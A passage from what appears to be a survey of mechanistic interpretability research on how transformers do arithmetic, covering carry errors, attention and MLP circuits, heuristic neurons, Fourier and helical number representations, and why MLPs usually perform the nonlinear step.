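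Larger models from 2025 also made errors at this threshold. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked them to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors began when it carried from a column that totaled 9 or failed to carry from one that totaled 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers. The carry errors looked independent, with a roughly constant chance of failure at each column totaling 9 or 10. Some occurred in columns that reach 10 without a carry from the right, so not all of them were failures to pass a carry through several columns.

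Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the column sums to the right of the digit being written, this quantity is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

For the thousands digit of 445 + 557, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.012 = 1.002, which rounds down to a carry of 1. For 445 + 554, it is 0.999, which rounds down to a carry of 0. A cascade is a case where $\Phi$ is very close to the threshold of 1, so a small error in the estimate can change the answer.

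When Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. Random noise in $\Phi$ with a standard deviation of about 0.05 reproduced the pattern with an $R^2$ of 0.80. With this much noise, a sum with $\Phi = 0.91$ would go wrong about 4% of the time and one with $\Phi = 0.99$ about 42%. A strict one-column lookahead could not determine the carry in either case, so comparing error rates on such sums in the same model could distinguish the two explanations.

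Wen and colleagues also found that more errors come from the carry than from the column sum. They used probes on the last layer to read the column sum and the carry, and rebuilt the digit from them when the model's answer didn't match. Using the true carry instead of the probed one made 96.0% of digits correct, compared with 90.5% when they used the true column sum instead. Pushing the last layer's activations towards a higher carry changed the digit, but this is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a push so close to the output can directly raise the logit of the next higher digit. They did not trace which heads and MLPs produce the estimate.

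## Addition in pretrained language models

GPT-J, Llama 3 and many other pretrained models write an answer such as 158 as one token, so they must compute the whole sum in a single forward pass. Researchers largely agree on which parts of these models do the addition. They disagree more about the method, which some describe as a large collection of rough rules and others as arithmetic with waves.

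### From the numbers to the answer

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They replaced the activation of each attention layer and each MLP, one position at a time, with its activation from a question with different numbers. The replacements had large effects in three places: the first MLP at the positions of the numbers, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position.

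This pattern suggests that attention carries the numbers and the late MLPs add them, but the late MLPs might only be passing the numbers on. To find out, the researchers patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Components that carry the numbers should still have an effect, because the numbers differ, while those that carry only the result should have almost none. The same attention layers mattered most in both tests. The late MLPs at the last position, however, fell from 40.2% of the MLPs' total effect to 4.4%, so they mostly write the result.

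Pythia 2.8B and two versions of LLaMA 7B showed the same pattern. The late MLPs' share was much smaller when GPT-J only had to look up a number in the prompt (8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%). When Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on questions with three numbers, its accuracy rose to about 40% and the late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested each of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA2-7B individually. They compared prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Fewer than 5% of the heads mattered, and most of those were in layers 12 to 17. Some attend to the two numbers and others to the operator. The MLPs had almost no effect on the right answer's logit before layer 17 and a much larger effect after it.

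Since both prompts contain the same numbers, this comparison finds heads whose output depends on whether there is a calculation to do. It would miss a head that copied the 42 in both cases. Knocking out the heads it did find cut accuracy on a set of simple word problems from 34.7% to 11.8%. It also changed the model's completion of "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172" from 8, which is correct, to 3.

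For the prompt "4 + 3 =", Zhang and colleagues compared what each MLP added to the residual stream with the vectors for the number tokens. The closest matches were 3 and 4 in layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1 in layers 20 and 21, and finally 7 in several later layers. The researchers suggest that the MLPs calculate step by step, from a rough answer to an exact one. However, this is a single prompt, and an MLP output that resembles the vector for 6 doesn't show that the model used 6 to compute 7.

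### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons to find out how the MLPs compute an answer from two numbers. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and found similar results in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", and covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

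As in the earlier studies, the circuit consists of a few attention heads, each copying information from one position to the last position, and most of the MLPs. When everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated, faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Linear probes recovered the answer well only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, where the circuit consists entirely of MLPs.

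About 200 neurons in each of these late MLPs, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operation matter only for that operation.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots show simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even, or to a pattern of digits. A neuron that responds to only one of the two numbers often has an output vector that favours no particular answer, and it probably supplies information to later layers.

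The researchers call each such pattern a heuristic and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". They listed types of rules and automatically tested every neuron against them. A neuron counted as implementing a rule if its most activating prompts overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation fit at least one rule.

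That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the rule types after looking at the neurons' patterns, there are many rules to match, and a neuron can qualify even when its pattern differs considerably from the rule. Removing neurons provides better evidence.

### Working out 226 − 68

A few rules together can determine that 226 − 68 is 158, although no single rule does. In the following table, the rule for results between 150 and 180 is the one from layer 24. The other three are invented examples of the kinds of rules the study found. Each rule adds 1 to the logits of the answers it promotes.

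| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The right answer, 158, scores highest even though every rule also raises the scores of some wrong answers. If we remove the rule for even results, 158 still scores highest, because the rule for results ending in 8 only raises the scores of even numbers. If we instead remove the rule for results ending in 8, 158 ties with 156 and several other even numbers.

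Removing rules from Llama 3 8B also had only a partial effect. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one rule to zero, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on prompts the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy presumably comes from overlapping rules, as in the table, and from neurons that aren't active on every prompt their rule should cover.

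In another test, the researchers used only a prompt's numbers and correct answer to work out which rules apply to it, then removed neurons belonging to those rules. This harmed performance far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply. The rules therefore predict which neurons a particular calculation depends on, which is much harder to explain as an artefact of lenient matching.

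A rule such as "result between 150 and 180" leaves part of the arithmetic unexplained. The neuron needs an estimate of the difference between the two numbers to activate on the right prompts, and the rule doesn't explain where this estimate comes from.

### Errors and training

Llama 3 8B may get a calculation wrong because the neurons whose rules cover it contribute too little to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 calculations the model got right with 50 it got wrong, and found that these neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the wrong ones. A shortage of rules isn't the cause, since the wrong calculations had more applicable neurons on average. The explanation is tentative because the difference in contribution was slight and the study compared so few calculations.

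The group also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, using intermediate versions (checkpoints) published by the model's developers. The neurons that implement rules in the final model took on those rules gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, neurons that kept the same rule to the end of training supplied 79% of the rules' contribution on average. Removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

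In the modular addition networks, a general mechanism replaced memorised answers. The study found no sign that the rules had similarly replaced an earlier method, but the earliest checkpoint it examined, after 23,000 training steps, was already good at arithmetic, so a replacement could have happened before then.

### Sums of waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, described the same kind of computation in terms of waves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, to add numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74% of new sums right. When they applied the logit lens to the outputs of individual layers, the logits rose and fell regularly along the number line. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher logits to all the even numbers.

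Any such pattern is a sum of waves with different periods. For the answer 108, a wave of period 2 peaks at every even number and a wave of period 10 peaks at every number ending in 8. A wave of period 520 has a single broad peak near 108. Adding a few of these waves produces a clear maximum at 108, even if the broad peak is slightly off 108. The short periods that stood out in GPT-2 XL were 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

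The researchers then filtered the waves out of the MLPs' outputs, the attention layers' outputs, or both. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods above about 10 | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Periods of about 10 or less | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but usually got the last digit right. When they instead removed the short waves from attention, it was off by less than 6. They conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines its last digit.

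The conclusion about size is well supported, but the one about the last digit needs qualifying. Removing the short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points if attention still has them, but by 51 points if attention has already lost them. The MLPs evidently supply information about the last digit as well, and attention can largely make up for its loss. The filter also acts only on waves in the logits, so it measures what a layer writes towards the answer. An attention layer could be passing on a last digit that an earlier MLP computed.

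The short waves seem to come from pretraining. The number-token embeddings that GPT-2 XL and several other models learned from ordinary text already contain them. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on sums from scratch, it reached 53.95% accuracy. When they kept the pretrained token embeddings fixed and started all other weights from random values, it reached 100% in all five runs.

### Numbers on a helix

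GPT-2 XL had extra training in addition, which could have changed its method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models without such training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that the residual stream represents a number $a$ by nine coordinates:

$$B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

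The first coordinate gives a straight line, and each period adds a circle. With a single period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with a changed first number and replaced the vector at that number with the helix's version of the original one. This raised the logit of the original sum's answer by up to 7.21, close to the 8.34 from restoring the complete vector. Using the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by only 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the fit doesn't work merely because the formula is flexible.

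The helix did less well than the nine directions of greatest variation on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. GPT-J's vectors for numbers must therefore contain something else that these tasks use.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in three steps:

- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position.
- MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum.
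- MLPs 19 to 27 turn the helix of the sum into logits.

Twenty of the model's 448 heads accounted for 83.9% of the heads' total effect. Five of these, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last position and pass on a sum that earlier MLPs computed. If GPT-2 XL has similar heads, they could explain why its attention layers write the last digit without computing it.

Preliminary results suggest that the straight line in GPT-J is too noisy to add numbers precisely on its own, and that the circles provide the missing precision. Without the noise, the line alone might be enough, since adding two lengths gives their sum.

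Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method a Clock, after the mechanism in small modular addition networks. The name goes beyond their evidence, because they could not isolate the step in which MLPs 14 to 18 combine the two helices. They show what these MLPs receive and produce, which is also compatible with a different way of combining angles. The helix of the sum also explained less of what happens in Llama 3.1 8B, which they attribute to its gated MLPs.

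### One adder for sums, months and hours

Feucht and colleagues studied this combining step in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" in two stages. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14, because August is the eighth month, and later layers convert 14 to February.

To show this, they took the part of the stream that holds the result of a month question and copied it into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or sometimes that sum plus 100. It never gave a month. For questions the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the patches still contained the correct sum, so these errors arise when the model converts the sum back into a month.

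The addition takes place largely in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons whose output vectors point most strongly into the subspace that DAS had found for the result. They found 28 such neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. Almost all the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in that MLP left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons don't compute the sums alone, because the attention heads and the other layers' MLPs were intact in both tests. In the second test, accuracy fell mostly on large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons that handle longer periods.

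The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group adds the two numbers modulo its period, as Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* illustrates with 6 + 8. For period 2, both numbers have remainder 0, and so does the sum. For period 5, the remainders 1 and 3 add up to 4. For period 10, 6 and 8 add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. A group's output vectors all lie in the plane of one circle, and their sum, weighted by the neurons' activations, points to the correct remainder.

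The gates help explain how a neuron can combine two numbers. One neuron with period 5 has a gate that opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5. Its other input responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. The neuron multiplies the gate's value by this input, so it is strongly active when six hours are added to 15:00, where the sum of 21 also leaves remainder 1.

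The formulas for adding angles require products of this kind, so this is the closest anyone has come to identifying the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. But only about 17 of the 28 neurons divide their inputs this neatly, and only for months, weekdays and hours. For ordinary sums, the gate and the other input both respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues also studied just one model. GPT-J's MLPs have no gate, so they must combine the numbers differently.

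### Rules or waves?

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. A rule about the last digit is a sum of waves, exactly. If $c_T = \cos\frac{2\pi(n-8)}{T}$, then

$$\frac{1 + 2c_{10} + 2c_5 + 2c_{10/3} + 2c_{2.5} + c_2}{10} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \text{ ends in } 8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Four of these five periods are the ones Zhou and colleagues found. The helix has only the periods 10, 5 and 2, but they are enough to identify the last digit, since $c_{10} + c_5 + c_2$ is 3 if $n$ ends in 8 and at most 0.5 otherwise. Waves with long periods can likewise add up to a broad peak between 150 and 180.

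The same neuron can therefore fit both descriptions. The period-5 neuron in Llama follows a rule about two remainders, and it also supplies one of the vectors that add up on the circle for period 5. Nikankin and colleagues examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and so did Kantamneni and Tegmark. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as a line plus waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, the modelled neurons kept about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

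The two accounts mostly describe different levels. The rules describe when individual neurons are active and which answers they promote, while the waves describe what the neurons read from the residual stream and what they collectively write to it. The helix can also explain how a neuron estimates a sum or difference, which the rules leave open. If the residual stream represents the sizes of both numbers along a line, the neuron can make this estimate with one dot product.

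These accounts still differ on whether the neurons form an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues hold that the model memorises the rules separately and that together they happen to produce the right answer. In the Fourier accounts, the rules are coordinated parts of one procedure. Examining neurons individually can't settle this, because the neurons of modular addition networks also look crude on their own, yet together they carry out a single procedure.

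For addition, the evidence from Llama's layer 18 favours coordination, because neurons with the same period jointly produce the right angle. There is no comparable evidence for multiplication and division, and the helix fits them poorly. The bag of heuristics currently describes those operations better, though it may describe procedures that nobody has worked out yet.

### Approximate size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

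In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

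This method needs no explicit carry. The approximate path already includes the ten that 6 + 9 contributes, and it only has to be accurate to within 5. If its estimate is further off than that, the answer will have the right last digit but be wrong by a multiple of ten. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of ten, as were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This pattern fits the two-path method well, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 uses it.

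The tracing method used on Haiku takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain how the heads find the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose 36 + 59 from those successes.

When asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Tracing its answer in that conversation showed the same two paths as before. Haiku's explanation describes the school method, which it presumably learned from text, and gives little information about how it computed the sum.

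### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Addition often comes up in text without a plus sign. Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in references to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku changed the year to 1998.

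Stolfo and colleagues had earlier compared digits with number words in GPT-J. They ranked the 4,096 coordinates of one late MLP's output by their effect. Half of the top 400 for questions with digits were also in the top 400 for questions with number words, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this more thoroughly by giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The form affected performance, with Llama 3 8B getting 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems.

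The researchers ranked the neurons in the late MLPs separately for each form and took those that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction, these shared neurons alone gave almost full faithfulness when each form's list included about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact throughout, so these results concern only the late MLPs.

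Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the failures come from differences in how active the shared neurons are, not from separate circuits. The transfer shows that the later layers can use these activations whatever the form of the question, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the failed run. The model may have misread the word problem long before the computation reached the shared neurons.

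Whether the neurons follow the same rules in each form is also less certain. Only 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition matched exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. For many of the others, the types partly overlapped across forms, since one neuron can match several. Some neurons may respond to different patterns in code and in words, or the 60% threshold may give them different labels when their activations shift a little.

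## Why MLPs often do the computing, and when attention does it

Once both numbers have reached the same position, the model still has to compare or add them. MLPs are usually better suited to this than attention heads because they can respond to a combination of two numbers, while heads mostly add up separate contributions.

### What a fixed attention pattern rules out

Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment. We run a model without MLPs, record every attention weight, and then run it again with those weights frozen. The logits are now a linear function of the tokens. If the prompt contains two numbers $a$ and $b$, the logit of an answer $c$ has the form

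$$\mathrm{logit}_c = f_c(a) + g_c(b)$$

The functions $f_c$ and $g_c$ can be arbitrarily complicated, and earlier MLPs could have processed each number separately, but the effect of $a$ can't depend on $b$.

A model of this form can't tell whether a sum is even. Let $D(a,b)$ be the logit of "even" minus the logit of "odd". Because $D$ is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$,

$$D(0,0) + D(1,1) = D(0,1) + D(1,0)$$

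The left side has to be positive, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are even, and the right side has to be negative. A single ReLU neuron solves the problem, since $a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is 0 for the two even sums and 1 for the two odd ones. The neuron can do this because it applies its threshold to the sum of the two numbers. Addition with any other modulus has the same problem, because the right answer's logit, averaged over all pairs, always equals the average logit of the answer one higher.

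Ordinary addition is possible in principle, because the formula $\mathrm{logit}_c = 2c(a+b) - c^2$ has the required form and is highest at $c = a + b$. But the correct answer's logit is only 1 higher than its neighbours'. For a sum of 200, that logit is 40,000, so a tiny relative error is enough to change the answer. Comparison has a similar weakness, because a linear readout gives only a weak signal when the numbers are close.

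This argument doesn't explain why GPT-2 small uses MLPs 8 to 11 in the year task, where only one number comes from the prompt. Each head has an internal width of 64, so its table of start years and endings can have a rank of up to 64, which is more than enough to approximate greater-than closely. Other information may take up the heads' limited width, though nobody has tested this.

### Attention is nonlinear too

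In an actual run, the attention weights change with the input. The query-key products and the softmax that determine them are both nonlinear. Some heads in modular addition networks use their attention weights to multiply, and the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use query-key products to compare a character count with the line width.

Attention can even do everything a plain MLP does. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove this by building a neuron out of a head. The head can attend only to its own position and to an extra token that never changes. If the neuron's input is $x$, the head gives its own position a weight of $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and copies $x$ from there. It copies 0 from the extra token, so its output is

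$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \cdot x + \frac{1}{1+e^{x}} \cdot 0 = \mathrm{Swish}(x)$$

An input of 4 gives an output of 3.93, and an input of −3 gives −0.14. Rescaled versions of the function come close to ReLU and to GPT-2's activation function.

This construction needs one head per neuron, so each layer of GPT-3, which has 96 heads, would need another 49,152 to replace its MLP. A head in GPT-2 small that divides its attention between two numbers can vary only the share that goes to the first. A layer's 12 heads therefore provide 12 such shares, while its MLP has 3,072 neurons, each with its own threshold. MLPs have an advantage in computing mainly because they have many more nonlinear units.

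### Finding the largest number in a list

Attention is well suited to finding a maximum because softmax gives the most weight to the highest score. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers with one layer, one head and no MLP to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

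The head's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each unit of a number's value, so after the exponential, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. Given 12, 52, 30 and 51, the head puts 77% of its attention on 52, 23% on 51 and almost none on the others. It copies whatever it attends to, so 52 gets the highest logit. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

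Lists with several numbers just below the maximum are harder. With 52, 51, 51 and 51, the largest number still gets 53% of the attention. Adding another 51 would reduce that share to 46%, and the model would probably choose 51 instead. A model trained on short lists can therefore fail on longer ones. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) describes how attention spreads out as inputs grow. In a test in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), accuracy at retrieving a maximum with ordinary softmax fell from 99.2% to 24.1% as the lists got longer. A much sharper softmax raised the lowest accuracy only to 43.4%.

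Gross and colleagues used their explanation of the four-number models to prove that the models reach a minimum accuracy. The simplest proof runs a model on all 16.8 million possible lists, which takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A second proof treats where the head attends and what it copies as separate steps, and checks only lists with at most three different numbers. It needs about four million times fewer operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. An even shorter proof, which relies on more of the explanation, guarantees 70.2%.

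The guarantees get weaker because a proof must assume that everything the explanation leaves out causes as much error as possible. Small unexplained effects in several parts of the model can then add up to a large possible error. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since applied the method to modular addition and related operations, where more detailed explanations also gave better guarantees.

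These models show that attention can find a maximum, but they had no MLPs to use instead. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has both attention and MLPs, and it compares numbers with MLP neurons. One reason may be that it encodes numbers roughly logarithmically, so attention scores proportional to the encoding would be almost equal for 50 and 51.

### Heads that count up by one

The next number in a series depends on only one earlier number, so a linear map can produce it. To find heads that do this, Gould and colleagues took tokens from eight ordered series, including numbers, weekdays, months and letters. They passed each token through the embedding, the first MLP, one head's output matrix and the unembedding. They called a head a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, the next member scored higher than every other member of the series. They found such heads in models with 31 million to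 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

In Pythia-1.4B, the first MLP's output contains a feature for each last digit. The feature for 2 is present in "32", but also in "February" and "twelve". The successor head turns this feature into higher logits for numbers ending in 3. When researchers replaced the feature for 5 in the vector for "fifth" with the feature for 7, the head gave "eighth" the highest logit.

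Such edits worked for 89% of the numbers from 20 to 29 and 53% of the months if the new digit was larger than the old one, but much less well if it was smaller. When the researchers replaced the 5 in "35" with a 3, for example, the head boosted 43 more than 33, because it also has a rough greater-than response that boosts numbers above its input more than numbers below it. The last-digit features don't have this bias, so it must come from something else in the vector.

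The head can do its part linearly because the first MLP has already prepared the number, so the successor mechanism also depends on an MLP. Many of the neurons in that MLP that matter most for counting up are active at every tenth number.

In GPT-2 small, it is harder to say which component adds one. The next member of the sequence usually appears in the logit lens only after MLP 9, but head 9.1 writes to the residual stream just before that MLP, so this result alone can't separate their contributions. Later MLPs sometimes change the prediction further. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, "six seven eight nine", the top token was the numeral "10" after MLP 9 and became "ten" only after MLP 11.

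Attention patterns aren't a reliable way to find successor heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for heads that attend to the latest item in a series. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the top candidates gave that item at least 78% of their attention. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave it 7% and put 91% on the token before. All three models still continued 76% to 81% of the series correctly.

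### Heads that fetch digits for multiplication

Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires many products of single digits. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units digits, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, plus any carry from the lower columns. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer using written intermediate steps, which they gradually removed. The model got every problem in its test set right, while the same architecture trained only on questions and answers got about 1% right.

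In the successful model, each first-layer head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about them at an intermediate position. When the model writes an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs. Bai and colleagues say that the first-layer heads compute "partial products", but their own formula for a head's output is

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

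where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are transformed vectors for the two digits and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the first. This is a weighted sum. It can identify the pair 3 and 4, but unless $\alpha$ changes with the digits, something else has to turn the pair into 12.

The first layer's MLP is the most likely place for the multiplication. A linear probe could estimate the running total, which includes the products and carries, after the second layer's heads wrote their output but before its MLP acted. So the multiplication seems to happen before that MLP. The probe is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding a function of one digit to a function of the other explains 83% of the variation in the product of two random digits. Ablating the first MLP at the storage positions while keeping the digit pairs available to later layers would be a more direct test.

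### The first MLP extends the embedding

The first MLP often has a large effect even on tasks that require no arithmetic. Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing a sentence with the right name contains only attention heads, yet knocking out the first MLP made GPT-2 small give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

At this stage the residual stream still mostly holds information about the token at the current position, so the first MLP can act like a second lookup table, turning each token's embedding into a more useful vector. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calls the result the "effective embedding". The researchers deleted the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP added its output. GPT-2 small's average loss on 3,000 web documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers did at least as well without the original embedding.

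One reason may be that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If the embedding went straight to the output, the score of "Obama" after "Barack" would equal the score of "Barack" after "Obama", because both are the same dot product. The first MLP can remove this symmetry. But the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices and its successor heads also rely on the first MLP.

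In number tasks, a large effect of the first MLP at a number's position is therefore weak evidence that MLPs do the calculation. The effect may arise only because later layers use that MLP's representation of the number.

### Comparing components of different sizes

Studies often patch one MLP or one head at a time and compare the effects. In GPT-2 small, this pits a large component against a small one:

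| Component | Weights, ignoring biases |
|---|---|
| One attention head | 4 × 768 × 64 ≈ 0.2 million |
| All 12 heads in a layer | ≈ 2.4 million |
| One MLP | 2 × 768 × 3,072 ≈ 4.7 million |

An MLP has 24 times as many weights as a single head, so it would look far more important than any head even if every weight mattered equally. Patching all the heads in a layer together, as Stolfo and colleagues did for addition, gives a fairer comparison, though the MLP still has twice as many weights as those heads combined.

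A head can also be compared with part of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, 128 neurons have as many weights as one head. The 100 to 200 most important neurons in MLP 10 are enough to produce a consistent greater-than pattern, so the MLP's size doesn't fully explain its role in the year task. This comparison still favours the MLP somewhat, because Hanna and colleagues selected its most important neurons.

Testing components one at a time can also understate the role of MLPs. In the name task, knocking out any single MLP after the first had little effect, but knocking out all eleven together lowered the average logit difference from about 3.6 to −1.1, so the model again preferred the wrong name.

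Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, measured the contributions of attention heads and MLPs in 50 small transformers. The models classify elliptic curves, which are equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, as having finitely many rational solutions (rank 0) or infinitely many (rank 1 in this dataset). The input is 128 numbers calculated from the curve. Each model has two layers, each with four heads and one MLP. The models classify about 99% of the curves correctly.

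On average, the second-layer MLP contributed 7.5 times as much to the logit difference as a single head, but it has eight times as many weights, so its contribution per weight was about the same. Konda's finding that all the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits is better evidence that the MLPs dominate, because the heads have a third of the weights in the two layers. Both figures include only direct contributions, so they leave out the information that heads supply to the MLPs.

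The neurons in the second-layer MLP behave as we would expect from the linearity argument. The most informative one takes a weighted sum of the input numbers and applies a threshold, so it is active mainly for curves of rank 0. Its weights closely match a formula that number theorists use to estimate the rank. That formula alone separates the two classes with an AUC of about 0.95, while a linear probe on the 20 most informative neurons reaches 0.992. The probe may do better because it combines thresholds on slightly different sums.

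### Which tasks should depend on MLPs

Adding separate contributions from two numbers isn't enough if the effect of one number on the answer has to change with the other. The required precision also matters, because a rough linear comparison can rank 60 above 10 but may fail on 51 and 50.

| Task | What it requires | Likely to do the main step |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a number from the prompt | find a token and copy it | attention |
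| Give the largest number in a short list | pick the highest score | attention, if the scores are far enough apart |
| Give the next number in a series | map one number to another | attention or an MLP |
| Give a year after the start year | map one number to many answers | attention or an MLP |
| Choose the larger of two close numbers | apply a sharp threshold to their difference | MLPs |
| Give the last digit of a sum, or a carry | combine two digits nonlinearly | MLPs |
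| Multiply two digits | form a product | MLPs, sometimes with attention |

More general experiments support part of this division. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, 2025) trained transformers with either the MLPs or parts of the attention mechanism frozen at their random starting values. It concludes that attention is largely responsible for reasoning about information in the prompt, while MLPs store knowledge with some help from attention. Models with frozen random query and key weights could still form induction heads. Addition uses both abilities if a model has partly memorised its sums, because the numbers come from the prompt and the rules for combining them are stored in the weights.

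Which component does the computing depends on more than the task. In modular addition, for example, it also depends on whether the network can learn its attention weights.

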